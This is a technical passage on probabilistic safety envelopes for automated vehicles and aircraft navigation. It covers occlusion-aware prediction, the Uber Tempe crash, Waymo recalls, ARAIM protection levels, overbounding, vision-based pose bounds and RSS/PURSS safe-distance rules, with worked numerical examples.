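With s = 30 m, the top speed is 15 m/s for a stationary obstacle and 13.1 m/s for a pedestrian walking towards the vehicle at 2 m/s. This rule provides what Koschi and Althoff call passive safety: if a collision occurs, the vehicle is already at rest. The rule can't prevent others from driving into the stopped vehicle.

People may also step out from the side. Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian who is 3 m from the vehicle's path and can walk at 2 m/s, so that she needs 1.5 s to reach it. The vehicle must either be able to stop before the van's front corner or get its own front past the corner within 1.5 s. The critical moment comes when the vehicle is just too close to stop. From there it needs (0.5v + v²/10)/v = 0.5 + v/10 seconds to reach the corner, which is at most 1.5 s if v is no more than 10 m/s. If the pedestrian might be running at 3.4 m/s, she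 needs only 0.88 s, and the limit falls to 3.8 m/s. (The calculation ignores the vehicle's length, so she could still run into its side.)

Worst-case assumptions of this kind make a vehicle slow down at every parked van. Earlier observations can also help here. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* describes a method that tracks how the visible area changes as the vehicle moves and uses this to narrow down where hidden road users could be. For example, if the vehicle saw that the space behind the van was empty one second ago, a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can be no more than 2 m into it now.

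### Assuming that others obey the rules

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) had already applied set-based checks to hidden areas. Koschi and Althoff's method also covers hidden pedestrians, cyclists and stationary obstacles, and adds more traffic rules. It starts from a field of view, the area in which the system is guaranteed to detect every road user. Wherever the edge of this area crosses a lane, cycle path or pavement that is relevant to the vehicle, the software adds a "phantom" road user, which could have any permitted speed. It then predicts the movement of phantoms and detected road users in the same way.

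The prediction combines several simple models of motion. One limits acceleration, another limits speed, and others restrict vehicles to their lanes, rule out sharp turns or require road users to obey right of way. Each model alone allows movements that a road user could not physically or lawfully make. The software computes a reachable set for each model and takes the intersection, which contains every movement that satisfies all the assumptions. The prediction therefore adds no miss probability, provided that the assumptions are true.

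Traffic rules can greatly change the permitted speed. On a single-track road with 30 m of visibility and a speed limit of 50 km/h, Koschi and Althoff allow for drivers who exceed the limit by 20%. A hidden oncoming car could therefore be travelling at 16.7 m/s, and the stopping rule permits the vehicle to drive at 5 m/s. Without the speed limit, the car could be travelling at up to 70 m/s, their general maximum. At that speed it would cover 35 m before the vehicle began to brake, so no speed would be safe.

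The guarantee is therefore a legal one, namely that the vehicle won't cause an accident as long as others behave acceptably. Koschi and Althoff argue that this is better than no guarantee. Their software also checks the assumptions against observed behaviour. It raises the assumed speed limit for a driver who exceeds it, and drops the permitted-area rule for anyone who leaves that area. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the published tool for this kind of prediction, likewise removes assumptions for each road user individually, which enlarges the predicted set and leaves less room for the vehicle.

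Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction in a BMW on four drives of 17 km each on public roads around Munich in March 2019. They recorded how often the software had to relax an assumption.

| Assumption | Share of cases relaxed | Average value after relaxing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians move at 2 m/s or less | 5.8% | 3.4 m/s |
| Pedestrians accelerate at 1 m/s² or less | 6.9% | 2.2 m/s² |
| Vehicles stay below 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.2% | 1.4 times |
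| Vehicles do not reverse | 2.0% | – |
| Vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.3% | – |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.1% | – |

Most of these cases came from measurement errors or gaps in the map data rather than from people breaking rules. The cause matters little for the envelope, since the vehicle has to act on the software's estimates. The prediction took about 10 ms per cycle, and the planner nearly always found a collision-free trajectory. In one of the exceptions, the software had no data on right of way, so it had to allow for an oncoming car turning across the BMW's lane.

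The planner ran on the recordings afterwards, because the authorities had not yet approved it to control the car on public roads. The drives also used a fixed rectangular field of view with no hidden areas inside it, so the phantoms stood at the limit of the sensors' range. The paper tests views blocked by other road users only at a simulated junction.

The system can relax a rule after a road user breaks it only if it can see that road user. It cannot react to a speeding driver behind a bend until the car appears, so designers have to choose more cautious assumptions for phantoms. Ordinary expectations can also be wrong about visible vehicles. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the safety risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion.

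### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her in the last seconds before the crash.

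| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

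Between 3.8 and 2.7 s before impact, the classification also switched several times between vehicle and unknown object. After each switch, the software stopped using the object's previous positions to predict its path. This is the opposite of the earlier mistake with the van and the cyclist, because here the software discarded an estimate that still applied to the same object. To carry a position forward, a system must establish that it is tracking the same object, but it doesn't have to classify that object.

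When Uber's software lost the object's history, it should have made its prediction more cautious. An object of unknown velocity could be moving in any direction at any speed up to the assumed limit, so its reachable set grows. Instead, the software treated the newly reclassified object as stationary, the narrowest possible assumption.

The second gap was in the software's rules. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. It could predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

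A reachable set that assumed a maximum pedestrian speed at or above her walking pace would have included the test vehicle's lane, because she did reach it. At 3.9 s before impact, the vehicle was about 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. The vehicle in the stopping example needs 50 m to stop from that speed. But a person walking at 2 m/s can cover 7.8 m in 3.9 s, so a vehicle that used this reachable set would also brake for people who are only walking along the pavement. Avoiding this unnecessary braking is a practical reason to assume that pedestrians cross at crossings.

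Koschi and Althoff's method also lets designers assume that pedestrians stay on pavements and crossings. The software drops this assumption for anyone already in the road, because that person is visibly breaking the rule. If the classification is uncertain, the cautious choice is to use the union of the reachable sets for all the classes still possible.

Perception was only part of the failure. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact, it suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because its design ruled out emergency braking when it could no longer avoid a collision. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its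 classification changes.

### A utility pole missing from the map's edges

Bajcsy and colleagues are right that additional information about obstacles will only make their safe set less conservative, but the result is safe only if the information is correct. A map entry that wrongly adds an obstacle makes the system needlessly cautious at worst, whereas one that wrongly rules out an obstacle can cause a crash. A missing entry can also cause a crash if the software treats the space as clear.

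On 21 May 2024, a Waymo vehicle without passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

- the pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of the harm a collision would do;
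- the pole was in the vehicle's intended path, for example while pulling over;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided.

The map and the perception system could each have prevented the collision. The four conditions aren't independent in an alley where poles stand beside the driving surface and vehicles pull over to pick up passengers, so the combination is less rare than it sounds. A blog commentary, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could probably drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, so ordinary test drives might not have exposed the fault. It also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing.

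Waymo updated both the software's response to poles and the map, adding hard road edges near poles. NHTSA (2024), the US road safety regulator, lists 672 affected systems, all of which had the update by 6 June. The new edges are the safer kind of map knowledge because a misplaced edge only keeps the vehicle out of space it could have used, but they protect only against mapped poles.

Some robots operate without supplied maps or rules. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* uses a vision-language model to infer rules from camera images, such as avoiding the area around a wet-floor sign, but rules inferred this way depend on perception.

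### Choosing the bound for the conditions

Knowing the weather or the light lets the system choose which set of calibration errors to use, but doesn't rule out any distances by itself. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading during taxiing. It estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. With equal numbers of both, the pooled accuracy would be 72.6%, which is too low for bright images and almost 19 percentage points too high for dark ones.

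Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model of perception for each condition, giving the probability of every output in every true state. They combine these models with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability of straying too far from the centreline. For a bright stretch followed by a dark one, this is the probability of straying in the bright stretch plus the probability of completing it safely and then straying in the dark one. They also derive rules that bound the probability when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance.

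The same idea works for the camera's distance bound. Suppose calibrating separately for each condition gives an error of at most 8 m on clear days and 20 m on rainy nights, each with a miss probability of 5%. A reading of 42 m then allows a speed of up to 16.1 m/s on a clear day and 12.5 m/s on a rainy night. Knowing the weather can also remove some of the correlation between sources, as in the earlier camera and lidar example.

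The choice of bound can itself be wrong. By the union bound,

P(miss) ≤ α + P(the system selects a bound that is too narrow).

If the system mistakes a rainy night for a clear one 1% of the time, the limit rises from 5% to 6%. That is again an average, and on a night when the system makes this mistake, the narrow bound may fail for most readings. If the system can't rule out rain, it should use the 20 m bound. Averaging the two bounds by their probabilities would give a bound that is too small whenever it rains.

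Watson and colleagues assume that an expert can list the relevant conditions and supply representative data for each. On the road, a system also has to recognise which condition applies, and it can fail to do so. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in June 2026, states that its vehicles could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A construction zone can change the lanes, the speed limit and where people may be standing, so a vehicle that doesn't recognise one may keep using prior knowledge that no longer applies. Software that identifies the conditions is therefore also a perception source, and its misses count towards the total α.

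## Satellite navigation as a complete example

Satellite navigation for aircraft combines most of the steps described so far in one calculation that runs during flight. Since the mid-1990s, hundreds of thousands of aircraft have used receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which the receiver checks GPS signals against one another. Its successor, advanced RAIM (ARAIM), adds other satellite systems, such as Europe's Galileo, and a second signal frequency. It is also meant to guide aircraft vertically. Standards for ARAIM are still being prepared.

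The result is a protection level, the bound on position error that the receiver computes for a required risk. For the landing approach described below, the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷ per approach, half a million times smaller than the 5% in the stopping example. Marzullo's rule tolerates a fixed number of wrong sources, whereas ARAIM lists possible combinations of faults, weights each by its probability, and stops when the remaining combinations are improbable enough.

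### Error bounds and fault probabilities

A receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. The receiver's clock adds the same error to every distance measured within one constellation, a group of satellites with a common operator. With two constellations, the receiver must therefore solve for five unknowns: three coordinates and two clock errors. Ten satellites supply ten measurements, five more than it needs, so it can check the measurements against each other.

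Organisations on the ground determine four safety parameters and broadcast them to aircraft:

- σ, a standard deviation that bounds the random part of a satellite's clock and orbit error;
- b_nom, a limit on its constant error in normal operation;
- P_sat, the probability that a single satellite is faulty;
- P_const, the probability that one cause has made several satellites of a constellation faulty.

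These probabilities require an exact definition of a fault. In *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) count a satellite as faulty when its ranging error exceeds a set multiple of σ at the worst location on Earth. They choose the multiple so that a normally distributed error would exceed it as often as faults occur. For a fault probability of 10⁻⁵, the multiple is about 4.4, so with σ = 0.75 m, an error above 3.3 m is a fault. Observers who apply this definition to the same recordings will count the same faults.

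Walter and colleagues estimate the fault rate as (k + ½)/T, where k is the number of faults observed in T hours. GPS had no constellation-wide fault in 11 years, or about 96,000 hours, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. As a precaution, they add one imaginary fault, which triples the estimate, but they recommend a still higher rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for vertical guidance. Multiplying this rate by the average time until users learn of a fault, about one hour, gives P_const = 10⁻⁴. They recommend 10⁻⁵ for single satellites. GPS had five single-satellite faults in those 11 years, none after 2012.

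The Russian system GLONASS has a worse record, with two constellation-wide faults since 2009 that each lasted about 10 hours. Even excluding the older fault, whose cause has reportedly been eliminated, the estimate of P_const is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Single-satellite faults rose from 2 in 2015 to 31 in 2016, and some satellites failed repeatedly. Walter and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't really apply to GLONASS, because it assumes that faults are unrelated and occur at a constant rate.

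### From fault hypotheses to a protection level

The reference algorithm is in the WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup's *Reference Airborne Algorithm Description Document* (2019). The receiver first lists its fault hypotheses. Ten satellites and two constellations make 12 possible fault events and 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. The receiver lists the no-fault case, then single events, then pairs, until the total probability of the unlisted combinations is below 8 × 10⁻⁸. It multiplies the probabilities of separate events, which is valid only if the events are independent.

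For each hypothesis, the receiver calculates a position without the suspected satellites. It uses weighted least squares,

x = (GᵀWG)⁻¹GᵀWy,

where y contains the measured distances minus those expected at an assumed position, and x is the correction to that position and to the clock. G describes the directions to the satellites and which clock error affects each measurement. W gives each satellite a weight equal to the inverse of its error variance, or zero if the hypothesis says it is faulty. If hypothesis k is true, solution k contains no faulty data.

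The receiver then compares each solution with the one that uses all satellites. If any two differ by more than a threshold Tₖ, it raises an alert or looks for a consistent subset of satellites. If all comparisons pass, then under hypothesis k

error of the full solution ≤ Tₖ + error of solution k.

A fault can therefore remain undetected, but its effect on the position has a limit. Gathering all hypotheses gives the equation for the vertical protection level, VPL:

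2Q((VPL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σₖ pₖ Q((VPL − Tₖ − bₖ)/σₖ) = P_V(1 − P_nm/P).

- Q(u) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than u standard deviations above its mean. For u ≤ 0 the algorithm replaces it with 1.
- σ₀ and b₀ are the vertical standard deviation and the largest vertical bias of the solution with all satellites.
- σₖ and bₖ are the same quantities for solution k, and the sum covers all listed faults.
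- pₖ is the probability of fault hypothesis k, and Tₖ its vertical threshold.
- P is the total permitted risk, 10⁻⁷ per approach, of which P_V = 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ is for vertical errors.
- P_nm is the probability of all fault combinations that the receiver does not monitor.

The factor of 2 is there because a normal error can go up or down, whereas a given fault pushes the position in one direction. The left side falls as VPL rises, so the receiver can solve for VPL by repeatedly halving an interval.

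### A case with three hypotheses

The reference document includes a numerical example with five satellites in each of two constellations, here called A and B. It uses P_sat = 10⁻⁵ and P_const = 10⁻⁴. Leaving out the ten single-satellite faults for now, three hypotheses remain. (The fault-free values of σ and b below follow from the document's satellite geometry.)

| Hypothesis | Probability | σ | b | T | Vertical risk at VPL = 18.3 m |
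|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | about 1 | 1.70 m | 2.41 m | – | negligible |
| A is faulty | 10⁻⁴ | 2.46 m | 2.89 m | 7.30 m | 5.16 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B is faulty | 10⁻⁴ | 2.44 m | 2.09 m | 7.26 m | 1.26 × 10⁻⁸ |

The unmonitored combinations are both constellations at once (10⁻⁸), one constellation and one satellite (2 × 10⁻⁸), and two satellites (0.45 × 10⁻⁸). That makes P_nm = 3.45 × 10⁻⁸, so the right side of the equation is

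9.8 × 10⁻⁸ × (1 − 0.345) = 6.42 × 10⁻⁸.

The two fault terms add up to this figure when the VPL is about 18.3 m. The document's result with all 12 faults is also 18.3 m, so the single-satellite faults barely affect the bound. If the receiver ignored faults and allocated the same risk to normal errors alone, the bound would be 11.6 m.

The term for a fault in A shows how the calculation reaches such small risks. Subtracting T and b from 18.3 m leaves 8.1 m, or 3.3 standard deviations. A normal error exceeds that about once in 2,000 times, and multiplying by the fault probability of 10⁻⁴ gives 5 × 10⁻⁸. This term therefore requires an accurate fault probability, but not knowledge of the error distribution out to one in 10 million. If A's fault probability were 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, as estimated for GLONASS, its contribution at 18.3 m would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, more than the entire permitted risk.

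In this example, each threshold T is 5.1 standard deviations of the normal difference between two solutions, which keeps the probability of a false vertical alert within 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. Halving both thresholds would reduce the VPL to about 14.6 m, but each test would then raise a false alert in about 1% of approaches.

### Permitting or refusing an approach

The receiver compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate. The operation in this example is LPV-200, an approach with vertical guidance down to 200 feet above the runway. Its alert limits are 35 m vertically and 40 m horizontally. The protection levels are 18.3 m and 13.5 m, both below the limits, so the approach passes this test.

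The reference algorithm has two further vertical tests for LPV-200, because keeping errors just below 35 m is not enough. The standard deviation of the normal vertical error must be at most 1.87 m, and it is 1.37 m in the example. The largest threshold for faults with a probability of 10⁻⁵ or more must be at most 15 m, and it is 7.3 m in the example.

If the protection level were 36 m, the receiver would reject the approach even if the actual error were 1 m, because it cannot measure the actual error. The dangerous case is the opposite, which aviation calls hazardously misleading information. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (2026) defines it by three conditions: the receiver reports its position as usable, the error exceeds the alert limit, and the user gets no effective warning within the permitted time. The 10⁻⁷ requirement limits the probability of this event.

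*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) adapts the method to streets between tall buildings. Because a valid bound can still be too large for the operation, it checks separately whether a protection level is valid and whether it is below the alert limit. A road vehicle might use a valid bound directly to limit its speed. In the stopping example, if a map shows a wall 50 m ahead of the vehicle's estimated position, a horizontal protection level of 13.5 m leaves 36.5 m of assured distance, which permits a speed of 16.8 m/s.

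### Overbounding

Real ranging errors don't exactly follow a normal distribution, but normal distributions are easy to add. ARAIM therefore replaces the true distribution with a more pessimistic normal one, a step called overbounding. The replacement must remain pessimistic when the receiver adds the errors of many satellites.

In the form that Walter and colleagues describe, each satellite has two bounding distributions with the same standard deviation σ, one centred at −b_nom and the other at +b_nom. Let F(x) be the true probability that the error is at most x, and let L(x) and R(x) be the corresponding probabilities for the left and right distributions. The condition is

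R(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ L(x).

The left distribution thus puts at least as much probability on errors below any x as the true distribution does, and the right distribution does the same for errors above x. If this holds for every x and the satellites' errors are independent, the inequalities also hold for weighted sums of those errors, such as the position error. If satellite i has weight sᵢ in the vertical position, the vertical error's variance bound is the sum of sᵢ²σᵢ² and its bias bound is the sum of |sᵢ|b_nom,ᵢ. These bounds are σₖ² and bₖ in the protection-level equation, once σᵢ also includes errors from the atmosphere and the receiver.

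In practice, the condition has to hold only for errors too small to count as faults, because the fault hypotheses cover larger ones. The organisations that set σ and b_nom must also allow for lasting biases, limited samples and changes over time.

A normal distribution with the measured standard deviation can underestimate how often large errors occur. Suppose 99% of errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m, and 1% from one with 5 m. The overall standard deviation is 1.11 m. A normal distribution with that value predicts errors beyond 5 m about 7 times in a million, but they occur 3 times in 1,000. For errors like these, which are symmetric and most frequent near zero, a bound centred on zero needs a standard deviation of 1.7 m to be pessimistic at 5 m, and 2.9 m at 10 m. The 1% of errors from the wider distribution therefore nearly triple the standard deviation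 that the bound assigns to the other 99%.

Using three years of satellite data, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Jackknife ARAIM* that the orbit and clock errors of most GPS and Galileo satellites had such heavy tails. They bounded these errors with either a single normal distribution or a tighter bound built from a mixture of normal distributions. To measure the effect, they simulated vertical protection levels at 288 locations worldwide, every 10 minutes for a day.

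| Satellites and type of bound | VPL not exceeded 99.5% of the time, at most locations | Share of Earth where VPL is below 35 m at least 95% of the time | Same, at least 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, normal | over 50 m | 15.2% | 0% |
| GPS, mixture | under 45 m | 88.6% | 7.8% |
| GPS and Galileo, normal | over 60 m | 0% | 0% |
| GPS and Galileo, mixture | under 40 m | 62.6% | 3.7% |

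With normal bounds, adding Galileo made the protection level worse, because its heavy-tailed errors required very wide bounds. Earlier studies had found worldwide coverage for GPS and Galileo together, a difference that Yan and colleagues attribute to those studies' optimistic error models. The mixture improves the results greatly, but very few places reach 99.5% availability. It is also slow to compute, taking a median of 60 seconds on a laptop for one set of GPS and Galileo satellites.

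The error never exceeded the protection level in the GPS simulation with normal bounds. However, 288 locations and 144 time steps make only 41,472 cases, far too few to confirm a risk of 10⁻⁷. The simulated orbit and clock errors also came from the data used to construct the bounds, so the simulation can't show whether future errors will be similar.

### Testing a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour

To test a receiver against a requirement of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly, engineers would need to simulate more than 300 million hours, or about 36,000 years. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026), in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*, explain how the draft standard for horizontal ARAIM avoids this. They write the risk as a sum over faults,

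P(failure) = Σₖ P(failure | fault k) · P(fault k),

leaving out the fault-free case because it contributes almost nothing. A failure here means that the position error exceeds the protection level without an alert. Dividing every fault probability by 1.2 × 10⁻³ makes faults about 830 times more frequent in the test. The permitted failure probability rises by the same factor, from 10⁻⁷ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵.

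The test then needs about 380,000 simulated hours. A receiver that just meets the requirement would fail about 32 times, and one with twice the permitted risk about 63 times. With a threshold of 45 failures, the test has about a 1% chance of rejecting the first receiver and about a 1% chance of accepting the second.

The simulated faults must be close to the worst possible, or the test would be too easy. Blanch and colleagues choose combinations of satellite errors that cause large position errors while keeping the measurements as consistent as possible. They increase each fault gradually until it would cause an error of 1.5 times the protection level, so the test includes the fault size that is hardest for a given receiver to detect. The trials cover 40 satellite geometries, from weak to strong.

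This procedure tests the receiver's algorithm using the fault probabilities and normal errors given in the standard. If satellites failed ten times as often as assumed, a receiver that passed could have about ten times the permitted risk. For learned perception, it is also much harder to say what the worst fault would look like in an image.

### What carries over to cameras and lidar

The calculation itself carries over well to camera images. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find the corners of a runway in an image and predict a standard deviation for each corner's position. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, then checks how far the fitted corners lie from the detected ones. The system rejects the image if these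 distances are large relative to the predicted errors. On the LARD dataset of runway images, the predicted errors were smaller than a pixel and agreed well with the actual errors.

That system could detect some faults but did not bound the error from faults it missed. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) added such a bound in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*. Their method is the closest equivalent so far to ARAIM for a learned perception source. They treat a corner's error as normal unless the corner is faulty, assign a probability to each fault hypothesis, and derive protection levels for all three coordinates and all three angles. They analysed how these levels depend on the number of image points, the pixel errors and the distance to the runway, and demonstrated the trade-offs on one illustrative runway. The demonstration does not establish how often a network misplaces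 a corner in service.

The same pixel error causes a much larger distance error when the camera is farther away. If a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels estimates its distance from the apparent width of a 45 m runway, a one-pixel error in that width changes the estimate by 11 m at 1 km and by 44 m at 2 km.

Four corners also provide little redundancy. They give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, so the system can still calculate a position without one corner, but not without two. The probability of two simultaneous faults therefore counts in full towards the risk. If each corner is faulty with probability p and the faults are independent, there are six possible pairs, and

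6p² ≤ 10⁻⁷ requires p ≤ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, only three unknowns remain and two corners are enough. The limit on p then comes from triple faults and is about 3 × 10⁻³.

Either figure would be difficult to justify for a network. Satellite fault rates come from years of observation under a fixed definition, whereas a network's fault rate depends on the scene. The TaxiNet network for taxiing aircraft, for example, was wrong far more often on dark images than on bright ones. Retraining the network can also make its earlier record irrelevant. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be highly confident and severely wrong on images unlike its training data. The predicted standard deviation is then no longer an overbound.

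Faults in an image are also often related. One misread runway edge can displace two corners. In the worst case, the network detects the four corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions. These corners fit a possible aircraft position perfectly, so the consistency check passes even though the position is wrong by the full distance between the runways. This resembles a fault in a whole satellite constellation, which ARAIM addresses by comparing it with a second constellation. A camera system would need another source for comparison, such as satellite navigation or a radio beacon.

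Even the meaning of a fault can change between scenes. *Exploiting Structure-from-Motion for Robust Vision-Based Map Matching for Aircraft Surface Movement* (2026) deals with taxiing aircraft that match camera images to a map. A long painted line shows the aircraft's sideways position but not how far along the line it is, while a painted number shows both. The software can also compute a best match when every possible match is bad. Similarly, if software that locates a vehicle by matching lidar data to mapped poles confuses two poles 5 m apart, the position may be 5 m off even though the lidar measured every distance correctly. The probability of that fault depends on how many similar poles are nearby.

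Some recent work fills the gap with assumptions. *AMISS* (2026), an ARAIM-like method for navigating by the Earth's magnetic field, assumes a fault probability of 10⁻⁵ in its survey data. This matches the GPS figure for a single satellite, but no comparable record supports it. *Integrity as a Control Problem* extends protection levels to positions that combine lidar, satellite and motion sensors, and still defines them as bounds that the true error may exceed only with the permitted probability. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) proposes using cameras and fibre-optic sensors to locate vehicles in road tunnels. It is more cautious, calling its error bound only a "candidate" until there is evidence of its coverage, how often it wrongly indicates safety, and how quickly it leads to an alert.

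## From the combined bound to permitted actions

The worst-case rule from the first section permits an action only if it is safe from every state in the combined bound. The probability that a permitted action is unsafe is therefore no higher than the bound's miss probability.

Designers can also limit the risk directly. With S for the safe set and β for the permitted risk, the rule is

permit action a if P(taking a leads to a state outside S) ≤ β.

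This requires a probability distribution over states, whereas the worst-case rule needs only a set. In return, it usually permits more. Suppose the camera reads 42 m and the true distance is normally distributed around that reading with a standard deviation of 6 m. The 95% interval is [30.2, 53.8] m, and its lower end permits 15.1 m/s. But half of the remaining 5% lies beyond 53.8 m, where that speed is still safe. A 5% risk limit doesn't count that half as risk, so it permits 15.6 m/s.

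The difference can be larger when the state has many parts. A set that covers the positions of ten pedestrians at once has to allow for errors in all ten, even if only one is close enough to matter for a particular action. The risk-limit rule counts only the errors that would make that action dangerous.

There are three common ways to check that an action is safe from a given set of states: safe-distance formulas, control barrier functions and reachability.

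### Safe-distance rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model therefore requires only that the vehicle never be to blame for causing an accident. In a fact sheet published by Mobileye, Intel describes RSS as a "safety envelope" that is independent of the planner and rejects proposed actions that could lead to danger.

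For a car that follows another, the distance is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision however hard the front car brakes, up to an assumed limit. The rear car may keep accelerating during its reaction time and then has to brake. In the version now in general use, the minimum distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the rear and front speeds, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's acceleration limit, b is the braking that the rear car will at least apply, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. With v_r = 20 m/s, v_f = 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²,

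d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 14.1 = 40.3 m.

The 2017 paper used a single braking limit for both cars. With that limit set to 5 m/s², its formula gives about 32 m between the bumpers. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 9 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values of the constants to regulators.

The formula treats the speeds as exact, so the system applies the worst-case rule by evaluating the formula at the least favourable point of the bound. If the front car's speed is known only to within 2 m/s, that point is 13 m/s, because a slower front car stops in less distance. This raises d_min to 43.8 m. If the bound on the gap is [44, 54] m, the vehicle can just maintain 20 m/s. The miss probabilities of the two bounds add, as they do for an intersection.

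| Change from the basic case | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 m |
| Front car 2 m/s slower | 43.8 m |
| Vehicle's own speed 1 m/s higher | 45.1 m |
| Vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 51.3 m |

In this case, the safe distance depends more on the vehicle's own brakes than on the error in the other car's measured speed. A slightly wet road can therefore increase that distance by more than a much better radar would reduce it.

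### PURSS: safe in every plausible scene

RSS relies on perfect perception, as Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues point out in *PURSS* (2020). Their method, Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS, replaces the single scene that perception normally reports with an imprecise one, which stands for every scene that is credible at a stated confidence. If Safe(s) is the set of actions that RSS permits in a precise scene s, and M is the set of credible scenes, then

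permitted actions = the intersection of Safe(s) over all s in M.

Czarnecki's slide deck *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* predates the paper's publication and shows how to build M from an ordinary object list. The system replaces each number with an interval and each uncertain class with a broader one, so an object that could be a car or a van becomes a vehicle. Interval arithmetic then gives the derived quantities, such as the gap between two cars.

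Interval arithmetic gives safe bounds, but they can be too wide because it doesn't account for relations between errors. Suppose a system places both itself and an obstacle on a map to within 2 m. Interval arithmetic gives an error of up to 4 m for the distance between them. But if a shared map offset causes both errors, they cancel and the distance is nearly exact.

Broader classes also let designers require different levels of confidence for different decisions. In Czarnecki's example, perception first determines whether anything obstructs the lane, then whether the obstruction is a moving vehicle or a static object. The first decision requires an error probability of 10⁻⁹ and a distance accurate to 5 cm, at all times within the permitted operating conditions. The second requires an error probability of 10⁻⁴, with errors of up to 25 cm in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, and only for 90%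 of the time. Whenever the system cannot identify the obstruction with enough confidence, it must prepare to stop, because that action is safe for both kinds.

With the numbers above, a gap of at least 44 m permits 20 m/s behind a car doing at least 13 m/s. If the obstruction might be stationary, the formula permits only 17.7 m/s. Not knowing what the object is therefore lowers the permitted speed by about 2.3 m/s, which is modest at this distance.

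The strict requirement is harder to meet. Czarnecki concluded that machine learning could not yet be assured well enough for collision avoidance, and suggested using it to anticipate risks further ahead. For example, a learned component might slow the vehicle near a school, while the vehicle still relies on simpler sensors to detect obstructions. PURSS clearly specifies what perception must do in either case, but someone still has to show that the true scene is in M as often as claimed.

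### Setting the envelope from a risk threshold

The worst case over an interval treats an unlikely front speed of 13 m/s the same as a likely one of 15 m/s. The risk threshold of Bernhard and colleagues takes the difference into account. Their envelope is the region that must stay clear, which here is the safe following distance. If E is the envelope that the vehicle applies and E_true the one it would apply with perfect perception, the condition is

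P(E_true > E) ≤ β.

Suppose the speed of a single car ahead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 15 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and everything else is as in the basic case.

| Permitted risk β | Front speed used | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.7 m/s | 42.6 m |
| 1% | 12.7 m/s | 44.3 m |
| 0.1% | 11.9 m/s | 45.5 m |
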